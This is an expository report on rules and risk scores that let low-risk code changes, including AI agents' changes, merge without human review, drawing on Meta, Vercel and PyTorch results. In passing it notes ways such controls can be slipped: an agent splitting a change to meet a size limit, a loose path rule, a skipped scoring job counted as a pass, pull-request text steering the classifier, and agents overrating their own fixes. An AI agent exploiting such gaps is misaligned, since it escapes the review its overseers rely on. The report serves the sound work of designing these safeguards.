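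In a later study, *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) found size much less useful. They examined 2,980 commits at Amazon's Prime Video, 149 of which had caused incidents according to the company's incident reports. They trained a model on different groups of measures and compared its F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only if the model finds most of the risky commits with few false alarms.

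| Measures the model could use | Flagged commits that were risky | Risky commits found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 92.6% | 78.8% | 0.846 |
| Structure of the code, such as nesting and number of functions | 85.3% | 77.8% | 0.809 |
| Extent of the change, such as lines and files changed | 54.1% | 60.8% | 0.565 |
| All groups except the extent of the change | 88.8% | 82.2% | 0.848 |

Kurup and colleagues conclude that the volume of a change is a noisy predictor of risk. Of the commits flagged by volume, 54% were risky, compared with 5% of all commits, but about four in ten risky commits were missed. Volume also added nothing to a model that already included the other measures.

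The study is weaker evidence about a limit on total lines than it appears, because Kurup and colleagues averaged the measures across files when a commit changed several. A 900-line change spread evenly over 90 files would have entered the model as about ten lines per file. A merge rule uses the total, which may predict better or worse than that average.

Size also produces false alarms. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (Niu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studies refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. In one of its examples, a predictor based on the standard measures classified a commit as introducing a bug. The commit changed nine files, adding 20 lines and removing 20, but every changed line only added a modifier, such as a keyword on a variable. Another commit added 63 lines, all annotations on methods.

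If the datasets wrongly labelled large, harmless refactorings as defective, the evidence that size predicts defects might be circular. Niu and colleagues corrected the labels of 355 commits in a widely used dataset and retested six predictors. LApredict's results did not change significantly, which suggests that mislabelled refactorings do not explain its success.

A large refactoring is harmless only if it contains no other changes. Niu and colleagues found that 15.8% of the statements they examined mixed refactoring with other edits, and they cite earlier studies in which commits with refactoring were more likely to introduce bugs. A reviewer who skims a 900-line rename could miss the one line that does something else.

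A size limit that sends only large changes to people can also direct reviewers' time to code where they find fewer defects per line. Suppose a 10-line change has a 4% chance of containing a defect and a 500-line change has a 20% chance. A reviewer who reads 500 lines can expect 50 × 0.04 = 2 defects in 50 small changes, but only 0.2 in the one large change. Researchers account for this by ranking changes by the likelihood of a defect per unit of reading effort, and the size limit does roughly the opposite.

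Size limits may also work less well for agents than for the programmers in the older studies. An agent can write 500 lines as easily as five, so a short change may not mean the task was small. An agent can also split a 600-line change into three pull requests that each meet a 200-line limit, even if nobody meant to avoid the rule.

### Five changes under one invented rule

The rule in this example and its thresholds are invented for illustration. The documentation agent may merge without a person if all these conditions hold:

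- The target branch is main.
- Every changed path is under `docs/` or `tests/`.
- Added and deleted lines total at most 200.
- The risk percentile is at most 20, where a higher percentile means that a model considers the change riskier than more of the team's other changes.
- The required check has passed on the head revision.

If any of the first four conditions fails, the attribute allows only level 3 and the agent waits for a person. A failed required check lowers the level to 2 because GitHub blocks the merge even after an approval. The agent can still push a fix to its pull request.

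All five changes in the table target main and have passed the required check. Their risk percentiles are invented too.

| Change | Paths | Changed lines | Risk percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation edit | `docs/` only | 40 | 5 | 4 |
| Login change | `login/` | 3 | 14 | 3, because of the path |
| Rename in the tests | `tests/` only | 900 | 8 | 3, because of the size |
| Test edit with one payments file | `tests/` and `payments/` | 30 | 16 | 3, because of the path |
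| Test edit without a score | `tests/` only | 25 | None | 3, because the score is missing |

The documentation edit merges at once. The rule doesn't check whether the text is correct, and a wrong refund policy on a help page could cost the shop money.

A three-line change to login code can let a customer log in without a password. The risk model gave the login change a low percentile and the tests passed, so the file path is the only attribute that triggers human review.

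The rule is too cautious about the rename. The agent renamed a helper function that appears on 450 lines of the tests, which counts as 450 deletions and 450 additions. A reviewer may spend several minutes confirming that nothing else changed. Raising the limit for all test changes would also let a 900-line rewrite of the tests merge without a person. The shop would do better to add a check that the change is purely a rename and apply the higher limit only when that check passes. Niu and colleagues built a tool that separates refactored lines from other edits, although they designed it for defect research, not for approving merges.

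### "Every path" against "some path"

In the fourth change, the agent did what looks like routine work on the tests and also edited a file in the payments folder. The rule's result depends on one word in the path condition.

| Condition | `tests/checkout_test.py` | `payments/timeout.py` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every path is under `docs/` or `tests/` | True | False | False: a person must approve |
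| Some path is under `docs/` or `tests/` | True | False | True: the agent merges alone |

If the path condition requires only some of the changed files to match, the agent could merge any payment change by adding a harmless edit to a test. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since a good programmer normally updates the tests along with the code.

Suppose the highest level in the formula is 4 for the test file and 3 for the payments file. "Every" takes the minimum, 3, while "some" takes the maximum, 4. Archetype's plan follows the cautious version by placing a pull request in the highest tier that any of its files falls into, so any change to the core engine puts the whole pull request in the top tier.

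A condition needs "some" when it adds a requirement and "every" when it removes one. "If some path is under `payments/`, the payments team must approve" catches the fourth change, but the same rule with "every" would miss it because one of the files is a test. In *policy-bot*, `changed_files` means at least one file and `only_changed_files` means every file. The names are similar enough that an author could choose the wrong one. Most pull requests would not reveal the mistake, because the two settings give the same result whenever all the files are in one folder.

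The shop could also try to protect payments by listing the dangerous folders and letting everything else merge. This rule handles the fourth change correctly, but if a developer creates a new folder called `refunds/`, the agent can merge changes there until somebody notices. If the shop listed the safe folders instead, changes in `refunds/` would go to a person until somebody decided otherwise.

Requiring every changed file to match an allowed path still leaves two gaps. The first is that in logic, and in Rego, a statement about every member of an empty list is true. If the program fails to fetch the changed files and receives an empty list, the condition holds even though no file was checked, so the rule should also require at least one file. The second gap is moved files. If an agent moves a file from `payments/` to `tests/`, GitHub can report it as one file with the new name and put the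 old name in a separate field. Open Policy Agent's example reads only the current name, and a merge rule written the same way would treat the removal of a payments file as a change to the tests.

### When the score is missing

In the fifth change, the test edit meets every condition the program can evaluate, but the risk model has returned no score. The invented rule fails closed by treating a missing score as too high. If the program replaced the missing score with zero instead, it would rank the change among the safest in the repository, and the agent would merge it.

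Existing products take the cautious approach in comparable cases. GitLab, a rival hosting platform, requires approval if a security scanner specified in a rule produces no report, according to its *Merge request approval policies*. In *policy-bot*, a rule that ends in an error counts as false.

On GitHub, the result depends on how the scoring program was skipped. If a whole workflow doesn't run because its path filter excludes the change, its required check stays pending and the merge is blocked. If the workflow starts but a condition skips the scoring job, GitHub reports that job as successful. So if a team makes the scoring job a required check but uses a condition to skip it for changes to the tests to save money, GitHub accepts the missing score as a pass.

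## Risk scores and the thresholds set on them

The shop's invented rule let a change merge without a human only if its risk percentile was 20 or lower. Meta uses two methods to get such a number. One is to train a model on past changes, some of which caused incidents. The other is to have a language model read the change and judge its risk, which requires no history of incidents.

### A model trained on past incidents

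Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, meaning a fault serious enough to affect users. The company first used it to relax code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it held back changes because traffic was high and few engineers were available for repairs. At first, release engineers decided which changes could go out during a freeze. Later, experts listed risky file paths, and Meta held back every change that touched them. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, report that the lists took constant work to maintain and blocked harmless changes, such as a new comment in a risky file.

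Meta replaced the lists with a logistic regression, a formula that weights a set of measures and turns the total into a score. The dozen or so measures, chosen from nearly 100, included the number of changed lines relative to the file's size, whether the file had been involved in an earlier incident, whether it belonged to a critical service, and how many changes the author had already merged. They did not include the code itself, so a reworded comment and a rewritten function could get the same score.

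The next version was a language model based on Meta's Llama. In training, the model receives the title, test plan and code of a past change, followed by a 1 if the change caused an incident and a 0 if it didn't. The score for a new change is the probability that the model assigns to a 1. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) counts 19 uses for the company's risk tools, though it describes their assessment of risk as imperfect and statistical.

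Abreu and colleagues tested the models on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, of which 305, about 1 in 600, had caused incidents. Meta's engineers had traced each incident to its cause by hand, whereas most research on defect prediction infers the cause from later bug fixes.

| Changes flagged | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the best language model | Incidents the language model left unflagged |
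|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 57.7% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 11.5% |

The same language model did about as well in another part of Meta, where it caught 39.4% of 160 incidents by flagging 10% of changes.

Changes were normally peer reviewed before deployment, so these records mostly contain incidents that reviewers failed to prevent. Mistakes that reviewers reliably catch rarely cause incidents, so the records contain little evidence that changes prone to those mistakes are risky. This does no harm during a code freeze, because a person still reviews the changes that go out. But a team that uses the score to skip review may underestimate the risk of changes that review was making safe.

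### What it means to flag 10% and catch 60%

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves and merges some changes without a human reviewer and uses the Diff Risk Score as one of its checks. The paper illustrates the score's purpose with a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Applied to 10,000 changes, of which 10 cause incidents, that model would flag 1,000 changes, including 6 of the 10, and leave the other 4 among the 9,000 it did not flag.

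| Group | Changes | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 4 | 0.044%, or 1 in 2,250 |

A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 994 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless. 40% of the incidents still come from the unflagged group, which has a low incident rate but nine times as many changes.

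If a model flags a share f of changes and catches a share c of incidents, flagged changes are riskier by this factor:

(c / f) ÷ ((1 − c) / (1 − f))

With f = 0.1 and c = 0.6, the factor is 6 ÷ 0.444 = 13.5. The total number of incidents cancels out, so the factor doesn't depend on how careful the team is. If c is instead the 42.3% that Abreu and colleagues measured for their best model, the factor is only 6.6. The illustration is about twice as favourable as that result, although Meta may have improved the model since.

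### What P5, P20 and P50 admit

Meta expresses its risk thresholds as percentiles. P5 admits the 5% of changes with the lowest scores, P20 the lowest 20% and P50 the lowest half. RADAR's other checks then remove some of these changes.

By default, changes written by people have to meet P5. In one of Meta's organisations and its partners, changes written by AI bots have to meet P20. The same organisations allow P50 for certain runbooks with strong safety records. A runbook is a prepared prompt that tells an agent how to make one type of change, such as removing unused code. The strictest threshold makes sense for people because they might change anything, while a runbook is limited to one narrow kind of change.

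In the 2023 test, the lowest-scoring half of changes contained 11.5% of the incidents. That is about 35 incidents, or 1 for every 2,600 changes. If risk rises with the score, the P20 threshold would have admitted at most 4.6% of the incidents and P5 at most about 1.2%.

Meta also assigns an extra reviewer to changes with risk scores above the 95th percentile, using a system that Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. Authors who try to merge without resolving the system's warning see a prompt and must give a reason to continue. In a randomised trial on more than 15,000 such changes, the system led to a 9.56% increase in the share whose final version scored below the threshold, while reviewing time rose by 0.45%. A lower score may mean that the change became safer, but the author could also have altered the features that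 raised the score without reducing the risk.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

A percentile ranks a change against other changes and doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of risk. If a faulty new agent made every change twice as likely to cause an incident, the ranking would stay the same and P50 would still admit half of the changes. In the example with 10,000 changes, the expected number of incidents in that half would rise from 1.15 to 2.3, if the model ranked as well as it did in Meta's test. Monitoring the share of changes that merged automatically wouldn't reveal the problem.

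More changes also mean more incidents, even if each change is as safe as before. If agents double the number of changes, P50 lets twice as many through, because it limits the proportion that can pass rather than the number.

How much this matters depends on how often a company recalculates its percentiles. It could instead keep last year's median score as a fixed cut-off. If changes then became riskier, more of them would fail, provided the model gave them higher scores.

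An absolute threshold doesn't depend on how risky the other changes are. Greptile, which sells automated code review, rates each pull request as low, medium, high or critical risk. It approves a pull request only if the risk is at or below a cap the customer chooses and its own review scores the pull request 5 out of 5. If all of a team's pull requests started to alter billing, which Greptile treats as critical, most would fail a cap of "low", but half would still pass a P50 threshold.

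However, a team can't tell in advance how many changes will pass, and "low" doesn't correspond to a particular incident rate. The cap is also optional. If a customer turns on automatic approval without setting one, Greptile can approve even critical changes that get a perfect review.

### Language models that read the change

Meta's automated reviewer is a language model that sorts the parts of a change into safe and risky categories. Removing unused code, adding tests or log messages, changing formatting, and editing documentation count as safe. Likely bugs, security flaws, performance problems, large structural changes, and a high estimated review effort count as risks. RADAR accepts the change only if the reviewer puts every part in a safe category, finds no risks, and states a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

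According to Adams and colleagues, this type of reviewer can recognise a large but trivial refactoring that simpler checks would treat as risky. It can therefore help with changes like the 900-line rename in the shop's tests, which a size limit would send to a person. For most AI-written changes, however, RADAR requires the fixed rules, the Diff Risk Score and the reviewer all to pass, so the reviewer can block a change with an acceptable score but can't overrule a rejection. One organisation at Meta has relaxed the score threshold for bots so far that it effectively relies on the reviewer instead.

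Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses a Gemini model to label each pull request in its largest repository as HIGH or LOW risk, as described in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The model reads the code, title and description of the pull request. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure should get HIGH, which means a person must review them. Styling, tests, documentation, refactoring and features that are switched off should get LOW, which allows automatic approval. The model must quote evidence from the code and explain its reasoning before it gives the label, so that the label is based on the code rather than the title.

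The classifier labelled 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH. By Vercel's definition, all of them should have been HIGH, so the rest were mislabelled, though some may have been harmless changes that only touched a sensitive area. Needless warnings were rare in the safest categories, at 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. Two fixed rules limit the effect of the model's mistakes: any pull request with at least 100 changed files is HIGH, and any change to files with a designated code owner needs a person.

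Meta and Vercel treat changes that are unfamiliar to the model in opposite ways. Meta's reviewer has to place every part of a change in a safe category, so an unfamiliar change goes to a person. Vercel's classifier rates a change LOW if it finds no evidence of risk. The difference would matter for the shop's price-rounding function, which was in a folder called `common`. A model that missed the function's effect on payments might find nothing risky in a change to it.

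A two-label classifier also has no threshold to adjust. Vercel had to rewrite the prompt to change how cautious the model was, and spent about three weeks doing so before it was satisfied with the accuracy. With a score out of 10, a team can quickly raise the threshold from 8 to 9, though it still needs to check how reliable a score of 9 is.

Anyone who can open a pull request can put text into the model's input, so the model's output should be able to trigger only a few fixed actions. At Vercel, these are an approval and a warning comment.

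### When a score is a probability

Percentile thresholds only need the model to put changes in the right order. To predict how many incidents a threshold will let through, a team needs scores that match how often incidents actually happen. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, call a model calibrated if its probabilities match the outcomes. Of all the changes that it scores at 0.8, for instance, 80% should turn out to be defective. In symbols:

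Pr(Y = 1 | S = p) = p, for every p

Y is 1 if the change is defective, and S is the score.

A model's raw score can be far from the probability of an incident because of how the model was trained. Incidents are so rare that Abreu and colleagues trained Meta's model on a sample with five harmless changes for every harmful one, whereas the test data had about 594. If the model were perfectly calibrated on the training sample, a score of 0.5 would correspond to odds of 5 to 594 in the test data, or a probability of about 0.8%. Converting scores this way keeps the changes in the same order, so their percentiles stay the same.

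Shahini and colleagues checked three defect predictors by grouping changes with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its changes that were defective. The average gap was 3% to 9% for LApredict, a simple model based on the number of added lines, and 33% to 35% for DeepJIT, a neural network that processes code and commit messages. Rescaling the scores to fit known outcomes helped DeepJIT a lot but made little difference to LApredict.

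A calibrated score can still be useless for ranking cases by risk. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns the average rate to every case. At Meta, such a model would give every change a risk of 0.17%, which would be correct on average but wouldn't help anyone choose which changes to review.

A language model's stated confidence is often far from accurate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. They then asked a second agent, built on the same model, to inspect each proposed fix and estimate the chance that it was correct.

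| Model | Average estimate | Fixes that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Rescaling reduced the GPT model's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but did not make the model better at telling good fixes from bad ones. Given one correct and one incorrect fix, it rated the correct one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the agents to look for bugs before they gave an estimate made them less overconfident. It may also have helped Gemini and Claude tell good fixes from bad ones, but the sample was too small to be sure.

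Newer models have since replaced all three, and the tasks were much harder than a typical low-risk change, so the results don't show that Meta's reviewer is overconfident. But they do show why a score of 8 out of 10 can't be read as an 80% chance of safety, or any other probability, until someone counts how many changes with that score turned out to be safe.

It takes many merges to measure a low incident rate. If a team merges n changes without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that its rate is below the 1 in 2,600 from Meta's test, the team would need about 7,800 changes in a row without an incident, which would take three years at 50 automatic merges a week. A smaller team has to rely on more frequent signs of trouble, such as reverts or disagreements with the label. Vercel puts an "Incorrect?" link on every assessment and adds confirmed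 mistakes to the classifier's tests.

### Whether scores for human changes suit agents

A risk model trained on people's changes may misjudge an agent's, because the same measurements can mean different things. Meta's regression used the number of changes the author had merged before, which is a sign of experience in a person. An agent can merge thousands of changes in a few months, and its account keeps that record even after the vendor replaces the AI model behind it.

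Agents' commits also differ from people's in size and description length. In a dataset of 7.8 million commits, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (*Agent or Human?*, 2026) found that Claude Code's commits had a median of 60 changed lines and 65 words of description, compared with 21 lines and 9 words for people's commits from the same period. A model that associates size with risk would tend to rate Claude Code's changes as riskier, while one that associates a thorough description with a careful author might wrongly rate them as safer.

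Larger changes from agents don't seem to cause proportionately more trouble. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain commits that later led to bugs. If so, a score that relied heavily on size would mostly send agents' changes to people unnecessarily. But the threshold depends on whether the score can identify the few dangerous changes among the agent's own, and low average rates of reverts and bugs don't show that it can.

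The evidence on that point is thin. *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of functions written by language models, still lists as an open question whether security-flaw detectors trained on human code work on such functions. Such models become outdated even when only people write the code. *KG-Commit* cites a 2018 study by McIntosh and Kamei, which found that the characteristics of bug-causing changes shift over time. The characteristics of agents' changes may shift faster. When Horikawa and colleagues trained a program to recognise agents' commits, the chance that it ranked a Copilot commit above a human one fell from 83% to 61% within ten months, then later recovered. The drop came as fewer of Copilot's commits followed a standard template.

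Meta partly avoids the problem by judging each runbook on its own record. To qualify for automatic merging, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, had few changes reverted or rejected by people, and merged a minimum number of changes, which Adams and colleagues do not give. The minimum is important because a runbook with the average rate of 1 incident in 600 changes would still have a clean record after 100 merged changes about 85% of the time.

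### How the costs of errors set the threshold

A threshold can send a harmless change to a reviewer or let a harmful one through. Vercel tuned its classifier to err toward unnecessary reviews, because it considered one extra review less serious than risky code reaching production unreviewed.

How strongly to prefer it depends on three quantities: the cost of a review (R), the cost of an incident (H) and the chance that a reviewer would catch the problem (d). If a change has probability p of causing an incident, a review prevents an expected loss of p × d × H. It is worth doing if that is more than R, which makes the break-even point:

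p* = R / (d × H)

Suppose a review costs $50, an incident costs $50,000 and a reviewer catches half of the harmful changes. Then the break-even incident rate is p* = 50 / (0.5 × 50,000) = 0.2%, or 1 in 500. In the example with 10,000 changes, the flagged group had an incident rate of 0.6%, so it is worth reviewing. The unflagged group, at 0.044%, is not worth reviewing as a whole, although some changes just below the flagging threshold might be.

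The answer depends on the assumptions. If an incident cost $500,000, the break-even point would fall to 0.02%, and the shop should review the unflagged group too. If an incident still cost $50,000 but reviewers caught only one harmful change in ten, the break-even point would rise to 1%, and reviewing even the flagged group would cost more than it saved. The shop should then look for a better safeguard, because the changes would be just as dangerous.

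The formula requires a real probability, so a percentile or an unchecked confidence score will not work. It also leaves out some benefits of review, such as spreading knowledge of the code within the team.

One threshold rarely suits every change because some incidents do more harm than others. During code freezes, Meta held back the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers were available to fix a fault, and the riskiest 50% during periods of very heavy use such as Black Friday. At Prime Video, Kurup and colleagues chose a threshold that favoured catching risky changes over avoiding false alarms, because their model was meant to be used to decide what could be deployed during live events. The shop could likewise accept a higher risk in documentation than in payments, where a fault stops customers from buying.

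## What happened where low-risk changes merge without a human reviewer

To use the break-even formula, a team needs to know how often unreviewed changes cause incidents. A team that has reviewed every change has no such figure. Meta, Vercel and a few smaller companies have stopped requiring human review for some changes and have published results.

Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year, changes per developer rose by 51%, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

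### Separate rules for each source of changes

RADAR first sorts each change by who or what wrote it. Each source then has its own conditions.

| Source | What Meta checks about the source | Risk score and AI review of each change | Daily cap | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic transformation | The program that makes the edits | No | No | None |
| AI-generated transformation | Its configuration | Yes | No | None |
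| Agent runbook | Its record over the past 60 days | Yes | Yes | None |
| Human author | Role, experience and on-call duties | Yes | No | After merging, or none if the change passes stricter checks |

A deterministic transformation is a program that makes the same fully specified edit throughout the code, such as replacing an old function call with a new one. Meta vets the program once and then accepts its changes without scoring each one. The program cannot make any other edit, but a mistake in it would affect every change it makes.

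Edits written by a language model vary with the surrounding code, so one good change doesn't mean the next will be good. RADAR therefore checks each change with its fixed rules, the Diff Risk Score and the automated reviewer. The fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.

Runbooks face the most conditions. Each change must pass the same checks, and the runbook must also have a clean record over the past 60 days, so two runbooks that make identical edits can be treated differently if one has a history of reverts. Meta permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure unsupervised, though this filter depends on people naming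 their runbooks accurately.

Human authors go through two steps. The first lets an author merge immediately and have a colleague review the change afterwards. To qualify, the author must have a suitable role or more than 10 merged changes in the past year, and must belong to an on-call rotation, the group that responds to faults. Engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. The second step applies stricter checks and removes the later review if the change passes. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

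### Daily caps and the delay before merging

Each runbook can merge a limited number of changes a day, from 10 up to 2,000 for those with good records. Adams and colleagues describe the caps as a way to keep one runbook from flooding the queue, but the caps also limit the damage from a bad runbook. If a fault takes three days to notice, a runbook capped at 10 can merge at most 30 bad changes in that time, and one capped at 2,000 can merge up to 6,000.

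After RADAR approves a bot's change, it waits for a configurable period before merging. A person can reject the change during this delay, but it merges even if nobody reviews it. The paper doesn't report how long the delay is or how many changes people rejected during it, so the delay's contribution to safety is unknown.

### RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 by the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. On its busiest days it reviewed about 25,000. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

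These ratios don't measure the effect of skipping review, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Meta's earlier test of the Diff Risk Score suggests how much selection alone can lower the incident rate. Engineers normally reviewed all the changes in that test, and the lowest-scoring half contained 11.5% of the incidents, about one eighth as many as the other half. RADAR's other filters, such as excluding sensitive code and restricting changes to narrow runbooks, could account for much of the remaining gap.

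To find out what human review adds, Meta would have to compare similar changes with and without it. It could send a random half of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and count the incidents in each half. Review would add little protection for these changes if both halves had the same incident rate. If the reviewed half had far fewer incidents, even a rate of one fiftieth would include incidents that reviewers could have prevented.

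According to a footnote, experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This seems to mean the experts thought a reviewer would not have caught any of them. That judgement is hard to make fairly in hindsight, and the paper does not explain how the experts reached it.

The paper also gives no absolute rates. If other changes at Meta still caused incidents at the 2023 rate of about 1 in 600, the reviewed changes would have caused them at one fiftieth of that rate, or 1 in 30,000, which comes to roughly 18 incidents.

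It is also unclear which changes the rates cover. The results table gives them "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", which include 203,570 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge. Some of these may have merged later with a person's approval, but others may never have merged and so could not have caused an incident. If none of these merged, the incident rate per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high, or one thirty-first of the rate for other changes instead of one fiftieth. That would still be low, but the revert rate would rise from one third of the rate for other changes to more than half.

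The two ratios may be so far apart because reverts and incidents measure different things. Developers can fix a fault without anyone declaring an incident, and they sometimes revert a harmless change as a precaution. RADAR appears to be much better at avoiding serious faults than at avoiding changes that developers later revert.

For a team deciding what coding agents may merge, the main limitation is that Adams and colleagues report one total for all sources. Deterministic transformations, which involve no AI, may make up a large share of that total. Changes by human authors may too, and a colleague reviewed some of those after the merge. The results for agent runbooks alone could be better or worse than the average.

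### The move from P25 to P50

During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50, which doubled the share of code changes that the score alone would admit. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's approval rate then reached 60.31%. They do not give the earlier rate, so readers can't tell how much the new threshold affected it. Meta also did not randomly assign code changes to the two thresholds, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that new sources, models or validation rules may have arrived at the same time.

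The paper presents the move as evidence that the threshold can be widened without making merging less safe. However, its safety figures are the same one third and one fiftieth, calculated over all 535,290 changes, so a rise in incidents among the newly admitted changes might not show up in them. Meta could check by calculating a separate incident rate for changes between P25 and P50, the only ones the relaxed threshold affects.

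RADAR reportedly reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make the reduction about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70%. The paper doesn't give either of the underlying times.

It also reports that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower. That is a modest reduction for changes that need no human reviewer, possibly because the figure covers every change RADAR reviewed, including those it passed on to people.

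### Vercel's rollout in three phases

Vercel tested automatic approval in a repository that receives more than 400 pull requests a week and had required a person to approve each one. In the first phase, its classifier labelled every pull request HIGH or LOW risk, but the label was an informational check that did not affect merging. This let Vercel compare the labels with its own assessments and adjust the classifier's prompt.

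In the second phase, the classifier posted its label and reasons as a comment on each pull request. A LOW label did not count as an approval until the third phase. Pull requests from untrusted authors, such as first-time contributors, still needed a human reviewer regardless of their label.

Before it began, Vercel set three conditions that would end the experiment:

- The revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times the baseline of 1.7%.
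- Deployment rollbacks, in which the team restores an earlier version of the product, rose above 7.2 a week, also described as three times the baseline.
- The engineers turned against the system.

Setting the conditions in advance prevents a team from explaining away bad results once it is used to faster merging, but these limits were loose. The 1.7% baseline presumably includes risky pull requests, and low-risk ones are much less likely to need a revert. A revert rate of 5.1% would have been 13 times the rate Vercel later found for low-risk pull requests that people reviewed. The rollback limit also implies a baseline of 2.4 a week, but the earlier figure in the results is 2.8.

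The experiment stayed far from these limits. Developers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that merged without review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that were reviewed. Rollbacks across the repository fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and none came from an automatically approved pull request.

This comparison is closer to what a team needs than Meta's, because the classifier had labelled both groups LOW. However, engineers could still ask for a review, and 43% of the low-risk pull requests got one. Engineers have more reason to ask when they feel unsure about a change, so the reviewed group may have contained the harder changes, which would have made the unreviewed group look safer.

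Two reverts are also too few to compare the groups. If all 1,184 pull requests had been equally likely to need a revert, both reverts would have been in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. The data are consistent with review making no difference, with review having some benefit, and with the unreviewed changes being safer because of how authors chose which changes to merge without review.

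One rollback during the experiment involved an incident, caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change HIGH and a person reviewed it, as the rule intended, but the reviewer missed the fault and approved it. Vercel calls its former mandatory reviews theatre, but one missed fault doesn't show how many faults reviewers caught.

The rollout saved time. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9, and reviewers who had handled 13 pull requests a week now handled just over five. They reached large, high-risk changes in 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of reviews of high-risk changes that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. If that increase reflects more careful reading, automatic approval may have improved safety indirectly by giving reviewers more time for high-risk changes.

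The busiest period for merges also moved from the afternoon to between 6 and 10 pm, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. Human review had tied merging to colleagues' working hours. Without that review, more changes may go live when few people are available to fix a fault. Meta held back risky changes at weekends during code freezes for this reason.

### How much a clean record proves

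The upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n clean merges follows from a short calculation. Suppose each change has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The probability that n changes in a row succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

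When p is small, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies this rule to a team that automatically merges 50 changes a week.

| Merges without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Time needed at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2 weeks |
| 500 | 0.6% | 10 weeks |
| 671 | 0.45% | 13 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 weeks |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 11.5 years |

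Vercel reports a bound of 0.6% for its 671 pull requests because it used the Wilson interval, a slightly more cautious method. Either figure is below the company's chosen safety threshold of 1%. But the bound is above the 0.39% revert rate of the reviewed pull requests, so the clean record does not establish that unreviewed changes were as safe as reviewed ones. A team needs about 3,000 clean merges to show a rate below 0.1%. Vercel merges roughly 230 pull requests a week without a reviewer, so it could reach that number in about 13 weeks.

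With one failure in n merges, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. A single revert therefore raises the total number of merges a team needs to show a rate below 0.1% from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

The calculation assumes that each merge is a separate test, which is a poor assumption for runbooks. If an agent makes the same edit in 2,000 files, the changes will tend to succeed or fail together. Those 2,000 merges may be little better than a few dozen varied ones for predicting how the agent will handle the next task. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. A fault in a rarely used part of the product may take months to appear, and until then the merge counts as a success.

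### Auto-approval for maintainers only

In May 2026, PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine-learning project that began at Meta, published a plan to build its own version of RADAR because Meta's system excludes open-source code. PyTorch was using the new version, called GreenLight, by November. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported that GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers.

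The plan limited automatic approval to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the affected files. An outside contributor's pull request would still need a person's approval, even if the change was identical. Author identity is a useful attribute because anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and some proposals may be malicious. A maintainer has already earned the project's trust and understands the code.

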